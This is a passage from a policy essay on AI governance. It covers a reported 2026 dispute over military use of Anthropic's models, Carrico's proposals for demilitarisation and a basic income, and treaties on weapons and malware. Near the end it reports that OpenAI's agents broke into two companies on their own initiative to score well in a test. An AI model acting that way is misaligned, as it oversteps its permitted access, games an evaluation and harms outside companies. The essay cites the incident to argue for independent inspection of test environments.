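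According to R Street, President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before put on an American company. The dispute set an elected president who wanted fewer restrictions against a company that voters cannot remove, so someone who wants both democracy and limits on the military cannot simply side with whoever won the election.

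### Carrico's remedies

Carrico would have recognised the problem. He had told Michael Anissimov that a citizen who loses a vote may accept the result and go on arguing. He proposed to deal with dangerous machines by making the armed forces weaker and more open. He wanted an end to secret military budgets, support for war crimes tribunals, and an economy in which nobody profits from war.

The dispute in February shows that demilitarisation would address a real problem. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had urged their employers to resist military pressure to relax their own limits, while both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had refused. One firm's refusal achieves little if another takes the contract, so a law that binds all of them would work better. But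 demilitarisation would not end the race, because the largest builders sell mostly to businesses and consumers, and private laboratories now hold the most important secrets.

A basic income would help with the last row of the table and might also help an engineer resign from a project that seemed dangerous, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a training run. It would also be expensive, even by the industry's standards. If the four largest spenders had given their entire 2026 capital budgets to the American public, each person would have received about $2,200 for the year.

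Treaties on automated weapons and joint policing of malware come closest to addressing the dangers of 2026. They don't depend on a theory of superintelligence, and governments that distrust each other may still want protection from the same attacks. But a treaty against malware is mainly a way to find and punish the people who release it, and OpenAI's agents broke into two companies in July on their own initiative, to do well in a test. A treaty could make OpenAI pay for the damage, but preventing the break-in would have required someone to inspect the test environment beforehand, with the authority to delay the test. Hibbard had proposed inspectors of that kind in 2003.
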